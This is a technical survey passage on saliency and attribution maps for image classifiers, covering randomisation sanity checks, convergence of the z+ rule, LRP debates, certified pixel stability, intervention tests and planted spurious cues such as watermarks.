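2. Replace the top layer's weights with random numbers and compute the map for the same class again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

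If a map hardly changes when layers are randomised, it can't depend much on what the network learned in those layers. The researchers randomised Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, in 17 stages. They also randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained, which shows how much a map depends on each layer.

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed in these tests. Guided backpropagation maps, and Grad-CAM maps multiplied by them, barely changed. Sixt and colleagues later found that a code bug had kept these maps identical even when the early layers were randomised. In their own tests, though, guided backpropagation still gave the same map after they randomised the last layer.

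In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it predicted more than 95% of them correctly. Such a network can only memorise the labels, so its accuracy on new images is no better than chance. If a method produces the same maps for this network as for a properly trained one, it can't reveal shortcuts, because a network learns those from the link between images and labels. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed here too, while guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the picture.

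The test's result can depend on whether the comparison includes the signs of the maps' values. One method multiplies each pixel by its gradient. For three pixels with values of 8, 2 and 0, gradients of 0.5, −1 and 3 give a map of 4, −2 and 0, while random gradients of −0.7, 0.9 and −2 give −5.6, 1.8 and 0. The rank correlation between the two maps is −1 with signs included, but 1 without them, because the pixels are then in the same order. Adebayo and colleagues found a similar difference for this method and for Integrated Gradients. The signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, but the outline of a bird stayed visible for several more stages.

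They also showed that an edge detector, which uses no trained network, produces pictures much like some attention maps, so a crisp outline around the object is not evidence that a map reflects the network.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to HiT, a vision transformer designed for patch-level interpretability. HiT's maps changed a great deal, but when the researchers randomised the classification layer, the rank correlation fell more steeply than the ordinary correlation. The choice of measure can therefore affect how sensitive a method appears.

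### How the upper layers lose their influence

Adebayo and colleagues did not test Excitation Backprop or the z+ rule. Sixt and colleagues did, and found that maps made with this rule hardly depend on the upper layers. This happens because, at each layer, the rule multiplies the signal from above by a matrix of nonnegative shares.

Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its probability to one neuron below and 40% to the other. The matrix then has rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). One class starts with all its probability on the first neuron, and another starts with all of it on the second. For lists without negative numbers, like these, the cosine similarity in the table is 1 when two lists are proportional and 0 when no position is nonzero in both.

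| Passes | From (1, 0) | From (0, 1) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.9231 |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.9968 |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) | 0.9999 |

Each pass divides the difference between the classes by five. After eleven passes, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds all four numbers to 0.5.

The product of the matrices is approaching a matrix of rank one, which has the form C = cγᵀ, where c and γ are vectors. Multiplying such a matrix by any starting vector v gives

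Cv = c(γᵀv)

The quantity in brackets is a single number, so the result is always a multiple of c. The choice of class changes only the size and possibly the sign of that multiple, and rescaling the map for display removes the difference in size.

Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of non-negative matrices converges to rank one if the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Their geometric argument treats the columns of the first matrix as arrows with no negative coordinates. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces each arrow with a mixture of the arrows, so the new ones lie between the old ones. With each layer, the arrows narrow towards a single direction. In terms of the random walk, the position after many steps hardly depends on the starting point.

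How fast the maps converge depends on the type of layer. A fully connected layer mixes every neuron with every other, so the maps converge quickly. A convolution mixes only neighbouring positions, and a 1 by 1 convolution doesn't mix positions at all, so the maps converge only within each position. They can then fail to show which features a class used at a position but still show how much that position counted. This matters for domain analysis, which is often about how the evidence divides between, say, the board and the street.

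Convergence is sometimes correct. If a network had only positive weights, each output would depend on both inputs almost equally after a few such layers, and a map of 0.504 and 0.496 would be right. But trained networks also use negative weights to separate classes, and the z+ rule excludes them. In the "horse" network, the rule gave the animal and the grass nearly equal shares, although removing the animal would lower the score almost twice as much as removing the grass.

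### What subtraction restores

Subtracting the second result in the table from the first leaves 0.008 for the first neuron and −0.008 for the second. A contrastive map sets the negative value to zero, and rescaling for display turns the 0.008 into 1. Subtracting in the opposite order gives a map with only the second neuron. Two classes with almost identical plain maps can therefore have completely different contrastive maps.

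The underlying convergence remains, as an example with three neurons per layer shows. The matrix in this example has rows (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). After subtraction at the top, one class starts from (1, −1, 0) and another from (0, 1, −1), so their positive evidence is in different neurons. After three passes, these become (0.063, −0.001, −0.062) and (0.062, 0.001, −0.063), and both contrastive maps highlight the first neuron and almost nothing else. The subtraction removes the pattern that all classes share, but the next most persistent pattern then dominates both maps.

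Sixt and colleagues expect the same in real networks. They agree that contrastive Excitation Backprop is more sensitive to the class than the plain version, but say its maps would become insensitive again if the network had more fully connected layers. In the networks that Zhang and colleagues used, enough sensitivity remained for contrast to improve accuracy on difficult pictures. Zhang and colleagues also stopped the backward pass well before it reached the pixels, so on VGG16 the signal passed through six layers of weights instead of sixteen. But three of those six are fully connected, so stopping early doesn't avoid the layers where convergence is fastest.

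### Measurements on VGG16 and ResNet-50

Sixt and colleagues tested whether real networks are deep enough for this to matter, using 200 ImageNet pictures with VGG16 and ResNet-50. They compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random one using structural similarity (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images and equals 1 when the images are identical. The similarity was very close to 1 for the methods that converge and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. The methods fell into the same two groups when they randomised the weights from the top down.

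They also measured convergence directly by starting the backward pass from five random vectors per picture, instead of from a class, and calculating the cosine similarity between the resulting signals at each layer. The similarity reached at least 0.99 for every modified rule except DeepLIFT and the basic rule of LRP. The z+ rule was among the fastest to converge, and its median similarity was above 0.999999 even on a network with just four convolutional and two fully connected layers.

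In convolutional layers, they calculated this cosine separately at each position. A value of 0.99 therefore means that the mix of features at a position no longer depends on the starting vector, but how the total relevance is divided among positions might still depend on it. The comparison with a random class tests for this, because SSIM would fall if changing the class moved relevance from one part of the picture to another.

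Allowing some negative relevance may not solve the problem. The αβ-rule still converged with the common setting of α = 2 and β = 1. With α = 5 and β = 4, it converged less on VGG16, but the maps were noisy. The researchers did not test the γ-rule, which lies between the basic rule and the z+ rule, so it is worth checking its maps at the chosen value of γ.

Sixt and colleagues offer three reasons why few people had noticed the problem. Nobody knows what the correct map should look like, so people can easily blame the network for a strange one. Most pictures in the standard datasets contain only one kind of object, so users rarely compare maps for two classes in the same picture. The problem also may not matter much for some uses. For example, maps of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans may need only local, low-level features, because the disease affects the whole brain and the scans contain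 no conflicting evidence.

### DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM

DeepLIFT explains the difference between a class's scores for the picture and for a reference, such as a blurred copy. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but the two mix at each layer because negative relevance becomes positive when it passes through a negative weight. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, so that each sign had its own chain of matrices, DeepLIFT converged as well. Keeping negative values therefore does not prevent convergence if they never interact with the positive ones.

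Grad-CAM avoids the convergence problem because it uses ordinary gradients and the activations of one late layer. But a map that depends on the class can still misrepresent the network. Sixt and colleagues cite 2019 work by Viering and others, who could alter Grad-CAM's maps arbitrarily with only slight changes to the network's architecture. They manipulated the network deliberately, so their result doesn't show how often Grad-CAM misleads on ordinary networks.

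Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, found errors in maps that nobody had tried to make misleading. They trained a network similar to VGG that could not use the lower part of the image. Most of the CAM-based methods they examined, including Grad-CAM, can still give positive scores to parts of an image that a network cannot use.

Grad-CAM can produce such errors because it averages gradients, which gives every position in a feature map the same weight, even positions that the layers above don't use. In domain analysis, a user could mistake a positive score at one of these positions for reliance on the background. The randomisation test wouldn't reveal the error, because the map still changes when the model's weights change.

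### A low similarity is not a high score

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to using the randomisation test to rank methods. Some of them helped develop LRP, so they are partly defending their own method, but their main arguments don't depend on LRP.

One argument concerns noise. For two patches A and B with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_AB, SSIM contains the product

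(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If both maps are random noise, their covariance is about zero, and the second factor shrinks to C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂). With variances of 0.04 and a typical C₂ of 0.0009, that is 0.011. Random noise therefore gets close to the best possible score on this test, although it contains no information about the network. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so a gradient map may change dramatically partly because it is noisy.

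Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should sometimes change little when the upper layers are randomised, because much of the network's behaviour stays intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake or grass, no upper layer can respond to it either, whatever its weights. In a residual network, the skip connections also carry information past the random layer. When they randomised one layer in the last block of ResNet-34, the new scores for the 1,000 classes were clearly correlated with the original ones. The LRP map changed little overall, and nearly all the change was in the part that passed through the random weights.

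Strong activations also tend to remain important. Take a group of n_L neurons whose activations are all K times those of another group of n_S neurons, and give both groups random weights with a mean of zero. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the weak group's total is at least as large is

½ − (1/π) arctan(K √(n_L / n_S))

This is about 6% for groups of equal size and K = 5, and rises to 25% if the weak group has 25 times as many neurons. A region that strongly excites the last unrandomised layer is therefore likely to stay prominent in the map after randomisation.

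Binder and colleagues compared the randomisation test with an occlusion test. For each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, they replaced the 30 regions a map ranked highest with blurred copies, one after another, and measured how much the model's output fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better on this test than plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and Integrated Gradients. The randomisation test had ranked guided backpropagation below all three.

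This result addresses part of the criticism, but not the part about classes. In a picture with one main object, hiding that object usually lowers the predicted class's score, so a map that always highlights the main object will do well whatever class it was made for. Guided backpropagation probably benefits from this, since its maps hardly depend on the class.

Binder and colleagues accept that changing a network's weights should change its maps, but they conclude that the test can show only whether randomisation has an effect and can't rank methods that pass. They also cite studies in which the same method passed or failed depending on the task and the network, so a result for ImageNet may not hold for X-rays.

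### Maps as a record of the input

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) defend these methods in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* by reinterpreting the maps. They argue that guided backpropagation, the z+ rule and similar methods show the input information that a network used, rather than a score for each input. On this view, a map may look the same after randomisation because a random network can also preserve most of the image.

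Their central theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer and random weights. If there are many neurons and their weights have no preferred direction, a rule that drops negative signals gives a map nearly proportional to the picture. A small example shows why. The picture has two pixels, so it can be drawn as an arrow, which here points at 20 degrees. The weights of eight hidden neurons can also be drawn as arrows, spaced 45 degrees apart. The ReLUs leave only the neurons at −45, 0, 45 and 90 degrees active. Class A gives the neurons at −45 and 45 degrees a weight of 1 and the other two a weight of −1, and class B does the reverse. The table shows the direction of each map.

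| Map | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −67.5° | 112.5° |
| Positive signals only | 0° | 45° |

The two gradients point in opposite directions, but without the negative signals both maps are within 25 degrees of the picture. The active neurons' weights point roughly the same way as the picture, so adding up any selection of these weights gives something like the picture. With thousands of neurons, both maps would come much closer to it. A second theorem extends the argument to deeper networks, where better alignment in one layer improves the alignment in the layer below.

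Zheng and colleagues found that, on VGG16, maps from a random network resembled the picture more than maps from the trained network did. In the trained network's maps, leaves and branches faded while the edges of a bird remained, which the researchers attribute to the upper layers not responding to the background. So the maps depend on training, but this doesn't show that they depend on the chosen class.

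The theory fits the z+ rule less closely than it fits guided backpropagation. Zheng and colleagues leave out the rule's normalisation because programs rescale maps before displaying them, but rescaling a finished map can't replace dividing by a different total for each neuron. Contrastive Excitation Backprop became much less accurate when Zhang and colleagues removed its normalisation.

Two of Zheng and colleagues' experiments compare the new theory with the earlier ones. In the first, they deleted most of the weights in the upper layers instead of randomising them, keeping only 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer. The maps lost much of their content. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence against the rank-one explanation, because they read it as predicting that no change to the upper layers would matter. However, Sixt and colleagues' theorem excludes matrices with zero or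 orthogonal columns, and deleting nearly all the weights makes such columns much more likely. The experiment therefore shows that the maps' insensitivity to the upper layers has limits, but it doesn't refute the theorem.

In the second, they started the backward pass from only the strongest 10% of a layer's activations, and then from only the weakest 10% of the non-zero ones. The two maps differed when the pass started from low layers but were the same when it started from high layers. This counts against the idea that strong activations explain the similarity. But for the z+ rule, rank-one convergence also predicts this result, since after enough layers any positive starting signal leads to the same map. The new theory's advantage is that it also covers guided backpropagation, which isn't a chain of non-negative matrices.

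Zheng and colleagues also propose a use for the maps that doesn't rely on reading them as scores. They feed the map back into the network as if it were a picture and compare the contributions to the class score with the original ones. If c lists the original contributions from the last layer's inputs and c* the new ones, the measure is

S = 1 − Σ|c* − c| / Σ|c|

If contributions of 3, 1 and −1 become 2, 1 and −1, S is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. With guided backpropagation maps from a ResNet-18, the images split into a high-S group and a low-S group, and the network made more mistakes on the low-S group.

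They then planted four kinds of backdoor, which are artificial shortcuts that make a network output a class chosen by an attacker. The maps highlighted all four. Two of the backdoors gave high values of S, so the information in the map was enough for the decision. The other two gave low values, which suggests that they worked only together with the rest of the picture. Natural domain cues may differ in the same way, so a cue that a map highlights might not have the same effect against a different background.

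### Where the dispute stands

Sixt and colleagues showed that a plain z+ map, taken down to the pixels of a deep convolutional network, gives almost no information about why the network chose one class over another. Neither reply overturns this. Binder and colleagues showed that how much a map changes after randomisation is a poor measure of its quality, and that some remaining similarity is legitimate. Their point about noise also applies to the comparison with a random class, so a similarity of 0.4 is not necessarily better than one of 0.8.

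The remaining disagreement is whether insensitivity to the upper layers is a defect. Sixt and colleagues think it is, because the last layer determines the prediction. Zheng and colleagues see it as a consequence of what the maps represent. But a network can carry information about the background through most of its layers and then give it no weight in the final score. If a map hardly depends on the last layer, we can't use it to tell such a network from one that relies on the background, which domain analysis often requires.

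A practical check is to compare the predicted class's map with the maps for a few random classes in the same picture. This takes one extra backward pass per class and doesn't require randomising the model's weights. If the street is equally bright in all the maps, the predicted class's map is no evidence that the network used the street to recognise the skateboard.

### Stability under small changes to the picture

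To tell noise from real dependence on the network, it helps to know whether a map stays the same when the picture changes imperceptibly. A noisy map may pass the randomisation test but will fail this one. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, developed a way to guarantee stability for individual pixels with any map method:

1. Make 100 copies of the picture with random noise added.
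2. Compute a map for each copy and mark the top K% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant.
3. Certify a pixel if it is very likely to get the same mark in more than a fraction τ of all such noisy copies.
4. Leave the other pixels undecided.

With τ at 0.75, a pixel marked important in 97 of the 100 copies receives a certificate, while one marked important in 70 does not. The certificate holds for any change to the picture smaller than

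R = σΦ⁻¹(τ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ at 0.15, R is 0.15 × 0.674 = 0.10. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence and applies to the combined result from the noisy copies, not to the original map. A stricter τ needs more copies. At 0.95, even a pixel with the same mark in all 100 copies fails, because that could happen by chance with a probability of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, which is more than the 0.1% allowed.

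Anani and colleagues tested 12 methods on 100 ImageNet pictures and five networks, though they did not run LRP or CAM on the vision transformer. RISE and LRP had the best balance of stability, localisation and performance when the researchers deleted the highlighted pixels. At the pixel level, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients had almost no certified pixels.

Their version of LRP used the basic rule with a small stabilising term in the top layers and the z+ rule in nearly all the convolutional layers, so a very stable map can come from a rule that converges. Sixt and colleagues had tested a similar mixture. They found that on VGG16 the class could change how bright each area was but not which details stood out within it, and that on ResNet-50 the mixture still converged across the whole picture.

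Anani and colleagues' localisation results are more favourable. They joined four pictures of different classes into a grid and counted how many of the pixels certified as important fell in the right quarter. On ResNet-18, LRP was almost perfect when K was 10%. The mixture therefore keeps enough information about the class to choose between four separate pictures, perhaps because ranking pixels brings out small differences. Choosing between separate pictures is easier than separating an object from its own background.

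Without such a test, stability is weak evidence that a map is useful. When Anani and colleagues stopped at the last spatial layer, plain gradients and guided backpropagation were among the most stable methods on the convolutional networks, but they located the right picture no better than chance. Their maps were stable because they were nearly constant grid patterns.

The guarantee also covers only very small changes. R limits the combined change over all the pixels, and a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If these run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly, each can move by about 0.00026, less than a tenth of one brightness level in an ordinary image file. A certificate can rule out imperceptible noise as the reason a region is bright, but it doesn't cover a new scanner or a different background, which changes a picture far more.

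## Testing whether a highlighted cue drives the decision

An attention map can suggest a cue, but to find out whether the decision depends on it, a user has to change the cue and run the classifier again. This is called an intervention. The user can remove the cue, replace it, or paste it into pictures that lack it.

### Removing, replacing and transplanting a cue

1. Collect held-out pictures that contain the cue, and record the scores of the suspected class and its closest rival.
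2. Cover the cue and record both scores again.
3. Replace the cue with something natural, such as a studio floor in place of the street.
4. Add the cue to pictures of other classes, and count how often the prediction changes to the suspected class.
5. Make each edit again on an equal area elsewhere in the same picture.

Step 5 is the control. It is needed because covering any part of a picture may lower the score. If y is the original score, the effect of the cue is

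(y − y_cue) − (y − y_control) = y_control − y_cue

where y_cue and y_control are the scores after covering the cue and the control area. Suppose a score of 6.0 falls to 3.5 without the street and to 5.2 without an equal area of buildings. The street then accounts for 1.7 of the 2.5 points lost. A control area should also resemble the cue in contrast and distance from the object, since covering a patch of empty sky may do less damage than covering anything with detail.

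Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the horse caption by both removing and transplanting it. When they cut it out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added it to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier labelled the picture "horse". Their neural network's output hardly changed when they removed the caption, but it changed a lot when they padded airplane pictures differently. These examples show that the caption can determine the Fisher vector classifier's label, but not how often it does.

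Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measure whether a cue drives the decision with a "spurious score". They take pictures that lack the cue and that the model doesn't assign to the suspected class, add the cue, and calculate the fraction that the model now assigns to that class. They call a model spurious if the score is above 0.85, and normal if it is below 0.1 for every class and cue they tested.

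Removal can miss a cue that transplantation would detect. If either the board or the street is enough for "skateboard", covering the street changes nothing while the board is visible. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports a case that may be similar. PRUE, a model that finds crop fields, takes one satellite image from the planting season and one from the harvest. Hiding areas of mixed cultivation in only one image had almost no effect, but hiding them in both had a large effect. The researchers conclude that PRUE has learned that these areas change with the seasons. A simpler explanation is that either image alone gives it enough information.

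### Interventions on the example network

In the invented "horse" network, setting an input to zero removes it completely. The table shows the scores for "horse" and "cow" after each removal.

| Removed | "Horse" | Change | "Cow" | Lead of "horse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5 | – | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Animal | 0.7 | −4.8 | 2.8 | −2.1 |
| Grass | 2.8 | −2.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Caption mark | 7.5 | +2.0 | 3.3 | 4.2 |

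The plain Excitation Backprop map therefore understates the difference between the animal (0.529) and the grass (0.471). The contrastive map also gives the animal 0.529 but gives the grass 0, so it omits the grass's support. Both maps give the mark 0, so neither shows that the mark lowers the score.

Removing the grass lowers both scores, so the lead of "horse" over "cow" (last column) shrinks by only 0.6 and the label stays the same. Removing the mark increases the lead by 2.7. The mark therefore affects the choice between horse and cow more than four times as much as the grass does, although both "horse" maps give the mark a value of zero. Step 1 also records the rival's score for this reason.

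### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion and insertion curves test a whole map instead of a single cue. For a deletion curve, one removes the regions in the order the map ranks them, highest first, and plots the output after each step. For an insertion curve, one starts with a blank or blurred picture and restores the regions in the same order. With N steps and an output of yₖ after step k, the area under either curve is

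(1/N) Σₖ (yₖ + yₖ₊₁) / 2

where k runs from 0 to N − 1. A good ranking gives a small deletion area, because the output falls early, and a large insertion area, because it rises early. Researchers usually plot the class probability, but the table uses the "horse" score.

| Order | Scores during deletion | Area | Scores during insertion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal, grass, mark | 5.5, 0.7, −1.0, 0 | 0.82 | 0, 4.8, 7.5, 5.5 | 5.02 |
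| Grass, animal, mark | 5.5, 2.8, −1.0, 0 | 1.52 | 0, 2.7, 7.5, 5.5 | 4.32 |
| Animal, mark, grass | 5.5, 0.7, 2.7, 0 | 2.05 | 0, 4.8, 2.8, 5.5 | 3.45 |

The plain map ranks the inputs in the first row's order, which has the best areas of the three. The contrastive map gives the grass and the mark the same value, so its ranking could match either the first or the third row. Its deletion area is either 0.82 or 2.05, depending on how the program breaks the tie. Contrastive maps usually contain many zeros, so anyone who includes them in a comparison should state how they order tied regions.

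The curves depend only on the ranking of the map's values. A map with values of 0.98, 0.02 and 0 would give the same areas under the curves as the plain map, although it makes the grass look negligible. A small domain cue also barely affects the area because it takes up only one or two of many steps.

### Why blanked regions mislead

In the example network, zero means that something is absent, but no pixel value means this in a photograph. A black patch over the street is itself a shape with sharp edges, and the classifier probably never saw one like it in training. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the classifier's output for such pictures extrapolation. The survey cites work by Hooker and others, who found that the damage from unnatural inputs could entirely explain a map's apparent faithfulness.

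Suppose covering the grass with a grey patch creates edges that the example network detects as lettering, which raises the mark's value from 1 to 2. The "horse" score then falls by 4.7 instead of 2.7. As a control, the same patch over an empty part of the picture creates the same edges and lowers the score by 2.0. Subtracting this from 4.7 gives 2.7, the correct effect of removing the grass. The correction is exact here because every ReLU stays active, but in a deep network it would only be approximate.

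Different ways of filling a region have different faults. Tokas and colleagues use seven:

- Black, white and the average colour of ImageNet erase the region's colour and texture, but leave a patch that is flatter than any real surface.
- Random noise avoids the flatness but adds visible static.
- Blurred noise looks smoother and contains nothing from the original region.
- Blurring the picture itself looks more natural, but keeps much of the region's colour.
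- Rotating the hue changes the colour and leaves edges and texture in place.

For each picture, Tokas and colleagues choose the fill that best removes the concept, as measured by SigLIP, a separate model that matches pictures with text. They don't use the classifier under test to make this choice, so they can't favour a fill simply because it changes that classifier's output. One can also generate a realistic background, but must then check that the generator doesn't add cues of its own. If blurring the street and replacing it with a studio floor have similar effects, the fill is unlikely to be the cause.

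### Planted cues

Nobody knows in advance which cues a classifier has learned from ordinary photographs, so it is hard to tell whether a map is right. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a cue in the training pictures of one class, then using a transplant test to check that the model relies on it.

Adebayo and colleagues planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-50, and for each cue they compared a model that relied on it with a normal one. They defined the ideal map for the model that relied on the cue as one that highlights only the cue.

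The table gives the structural similarity between maps for the tag in hand X-rays, where 1 means the maps are identical. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of noisy copies of a picture.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag present: model that uses it and ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag present: normal model and ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
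| Tag absent: both models | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they also tended to highlight it when the model ignored it. For the dog photographs, the normal model's gradient maps were slightly closer to the ideal map than those of the model that used the tag (0.76 versus 0.71). None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

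The last row represents a user who doesn't know about the tag and has only pictures without it. The researchers concluded that the maps would not reliably alert this user to the tag. There is some doubt about this conclusion, because similarities below 0.4 mean that the two models' maps differed noticeably. Comparing two normal models would show how much of this difference is ordinary variation between training runs. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds with another way to compare explanations from models with and without a planted cue, and argues that some methods may be able to detect unknown cues.

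Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. Only some participants knew that the model might use a spurious cue. Among those who did not know, the median rating for a spurious model was 3 with SmoothGrad maps and 4 with no explanation. The maps may have raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the model.

Among warned participants, only TCAV users gave spurious models a median rating below 3. TCAV measures how sensitive a class prediction is to a concept the user names, so it can test for a tag only if the user thinks to name it.

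The study is now mainly of historical interest because it tested older methods and networks. Researchers can still follow its advice for checking a suspected cue by computing attention maps on pictures that contain the cue, for the class that the cue supports.

### Salience or use

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, went further in February 2026. They argue that maps mostly highlight whatever stands out in a picture, regardless of whether the model learned to use it for the task. They added a translucent watermark to some of 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and trained a small convolutional network in three settings:

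- In the confounded setting, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark.
- In the balanced setting, half of each class had it.
- In the third setting, no training picture had it.

Each setting had 25 networks, one for each combination of five data splits and five random starts. The confounded networks learned the shortcut. Their AUC (100 is perfect, 50 is chance) was 92.3 on new pictures with the same link between watermark and class, but 79.0 on balanced pictures.

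The researchers then mapped every test picture with and without the watermark. They measured the watermark's enrichment by dividing its share of the map's total by its share of the picture's area. They call this ratio the relative importance on the watermark (RIW).

The table's first three numeric columns give the average RIW for dog pictures with the watermark. The last two give the percentage of the variation in RIW explained by whether the test picture had the watermark, and by whether the training was confounded or balanced. Gradient SHAP is related to Integrated Gradients and uses random sampling.

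| Method | Confounded | Balanced | No watermark in training | Watermark in picture | Type of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.36 | 1.21 | 1.72 | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.80 | 1.64 | 2.31 | 64% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.79 | 1.63 | 2.26 | 63% | 2% |
| LRP, basic rule | 1.84 | 1.65 | 2.17 | 67% | 3% |
| LRP, αβ-rule | 1.94 | 1.62 | 2.87 | 54% | 3% |

All five methods gave the watermark slightly more importance when it predicted the class than when it didn't. But they gave it the most importance in networks trained without it. An edge detector, which uses no network, gave it 1.58. A user who saw a bright watermark on a map therefore couldn't conclude that the network had learned to associate it with dogs.

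The researchers also reversed the encoding of the pictures, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white. The networks trained on these pictures were about as accurate, but adding the watermark lowered the importance that Gradient SHAP and the basic rule assigned to its area, probably because these methods multiply by the pixel values. If a bright pixel has a value of 0.9 and a gradient of 0.5, the product is 0.45. In the reversed encoding, the same pixel has a value of 0.1 and a gradient of −0.5, so the product is −0.05.

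A second experiment changed the lightness of whole pictures of animals and vehicles. Every method except deconvolution assigned more importance to lightness in brighter pictures, whether or not lightness had predicted the class in training.

Clark and colleagues apply this result to the horse captions. Lapuschkin and colleagues saw a bright caption on the map, and the caption was also linked to the class. Clark and colleagues argue that this doesn't show the map revealed what the model had learned, because the caption might have been bright anyway.

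The case that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the caption rests on interventions as well as the map. Removing the caption from the horse picture and adding it to the car picture both changed the classifier's label, which salience in a map can't explain. The neural network's map for the same horse picture highlighted the horse and rider instead of the caption, and removing the caption hardly affected the network's output. Both maps therefore agreed with the interventions in this case. However, comparing the maps isn't entirely fair because the researchers used different LRP rules for the two models.

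The criticism is stronger when nobody has intervened on the cue. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) found high relevance on the caption for a VGG16 trained on the same dataset, and took this as confirmation that the network relied on it. Given Clark and colleagues' results, that map alone is weak evidence of reliance.

Defenders can also argue that the maps may have correctly highlighted the watermark even in networks that never learned to use it, because a map is supposed to show whatever affected the output. The networks trained without watermarks had an AUC of 89.8 on clean pictures, 87.1 when half of each class had the watermark, and 84.7 when it was mostly on dogs. The extra drop when it was mostly on dogs suggests that the watermark pushed their scores towards "cat". Clark and colleagues did not measure how much the watermark changed the output for each picture, so their data can't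 show how often the highlighting was justified.

This defense is harder to make for the balanced networks. Their AUC was 88.6 on balanced pictures and 89.2 on clean ones, so the watermark hardly affected their performance, but it was still bright on the maps. Clark and colleagues point out that a network may need to process a watermark to subtract it from the animal behind it. If that processing adds 3 to the score at some pixels and takes away 3 at others, the total effect is zero. The researchers took absolute values, which would give a total of 6, whereas signed maps might have shown the cancellation.

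Another objection is that the results with Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP depend on using a black reference picture. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that an all-zero reference is almost always wrong for images, and recommends a blurred or average picture. Clark and colleagues used the programs' default settings, which often follow the developers' recommendations. This also kept their study comparable with that of Lapuschkin and colleagues. They did not test Grad-CAM, Excitation Backprop, or any network larger than their small one.

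These replies support the idea that maps can show what affected an output, but a map still isn't a reliable test for shortcuts. A watermark that the network subtracts can look the same on the map as one it uses to recognise dogs, and the difference matters when the watermark disappears in a new domain. Adding the watermark to clean pictures and measuring the change in the "dog" score would distinguish the two cases.

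### When the cue is missing from the picture

A classifier may make a mistake because an expected cue is missing, but a map can only highlight what is in the picture. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) put a red square in the bottom right corner of training pictures of sheep, left the pictures of cows unchanged, and fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to tell the two apart. The network then often labelled sheep without the square as cows. For one of these pictures, the Grad-CAM map mainly highlighted the sheep.

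A made-up example shows why this map can't reveal the cause. Suppose wool adds 1 to the "sheep" score and the red square adds 4, while the "cow" score is always 2. A training image of a sheep with the square scores 5 for "sheep" and is classified correctly. Without the square, a sheep scores 1, so the model predicts "cow". A "sheep" map of that second image can highlight only the wool, because the square that would have added the other 4 points isn't there.

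Bacha and George looked for the cause in the training data. They measured how similar two pictures are to the network by comparing the gradients of their losses with respect to the weights:

S = cos(∇L_test, ∇L_train)

A small training step that reduces the loss on the training picture should also reduce the loss on the test picture if S is positive, and increase it if S is negative. The gradient of S with respect to the training picture's pixels gives a map of the parts that most affect S. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training pictures showed sheep with the red square, and the maps highlighted the square.

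A small regression problem illustrates the idea. The correct answer is the sum of two features, but only one training example, (0, 2), has a non-zero second feature. With a regularisation strength of 1, the model predicts 3 × 2² / (2² + 1) = 2.4 for a new example (0, 3). The prediction comes entirely from that training example's second feature, and the researchers' formula attributes all of it to that feature.

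They also tested the maps on 1,000 pairs of training and test pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They kept the 20% of pixels with the highest map values in each training picture, filled the rest with the average colour, and took one training step. This lowered the loss on the test picture by 0.078 on average, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. So the maps found pixels that mattered in training. However, the random pixels were scattered and the chosen ones probably formed connected areas, which may explain part of the difference.

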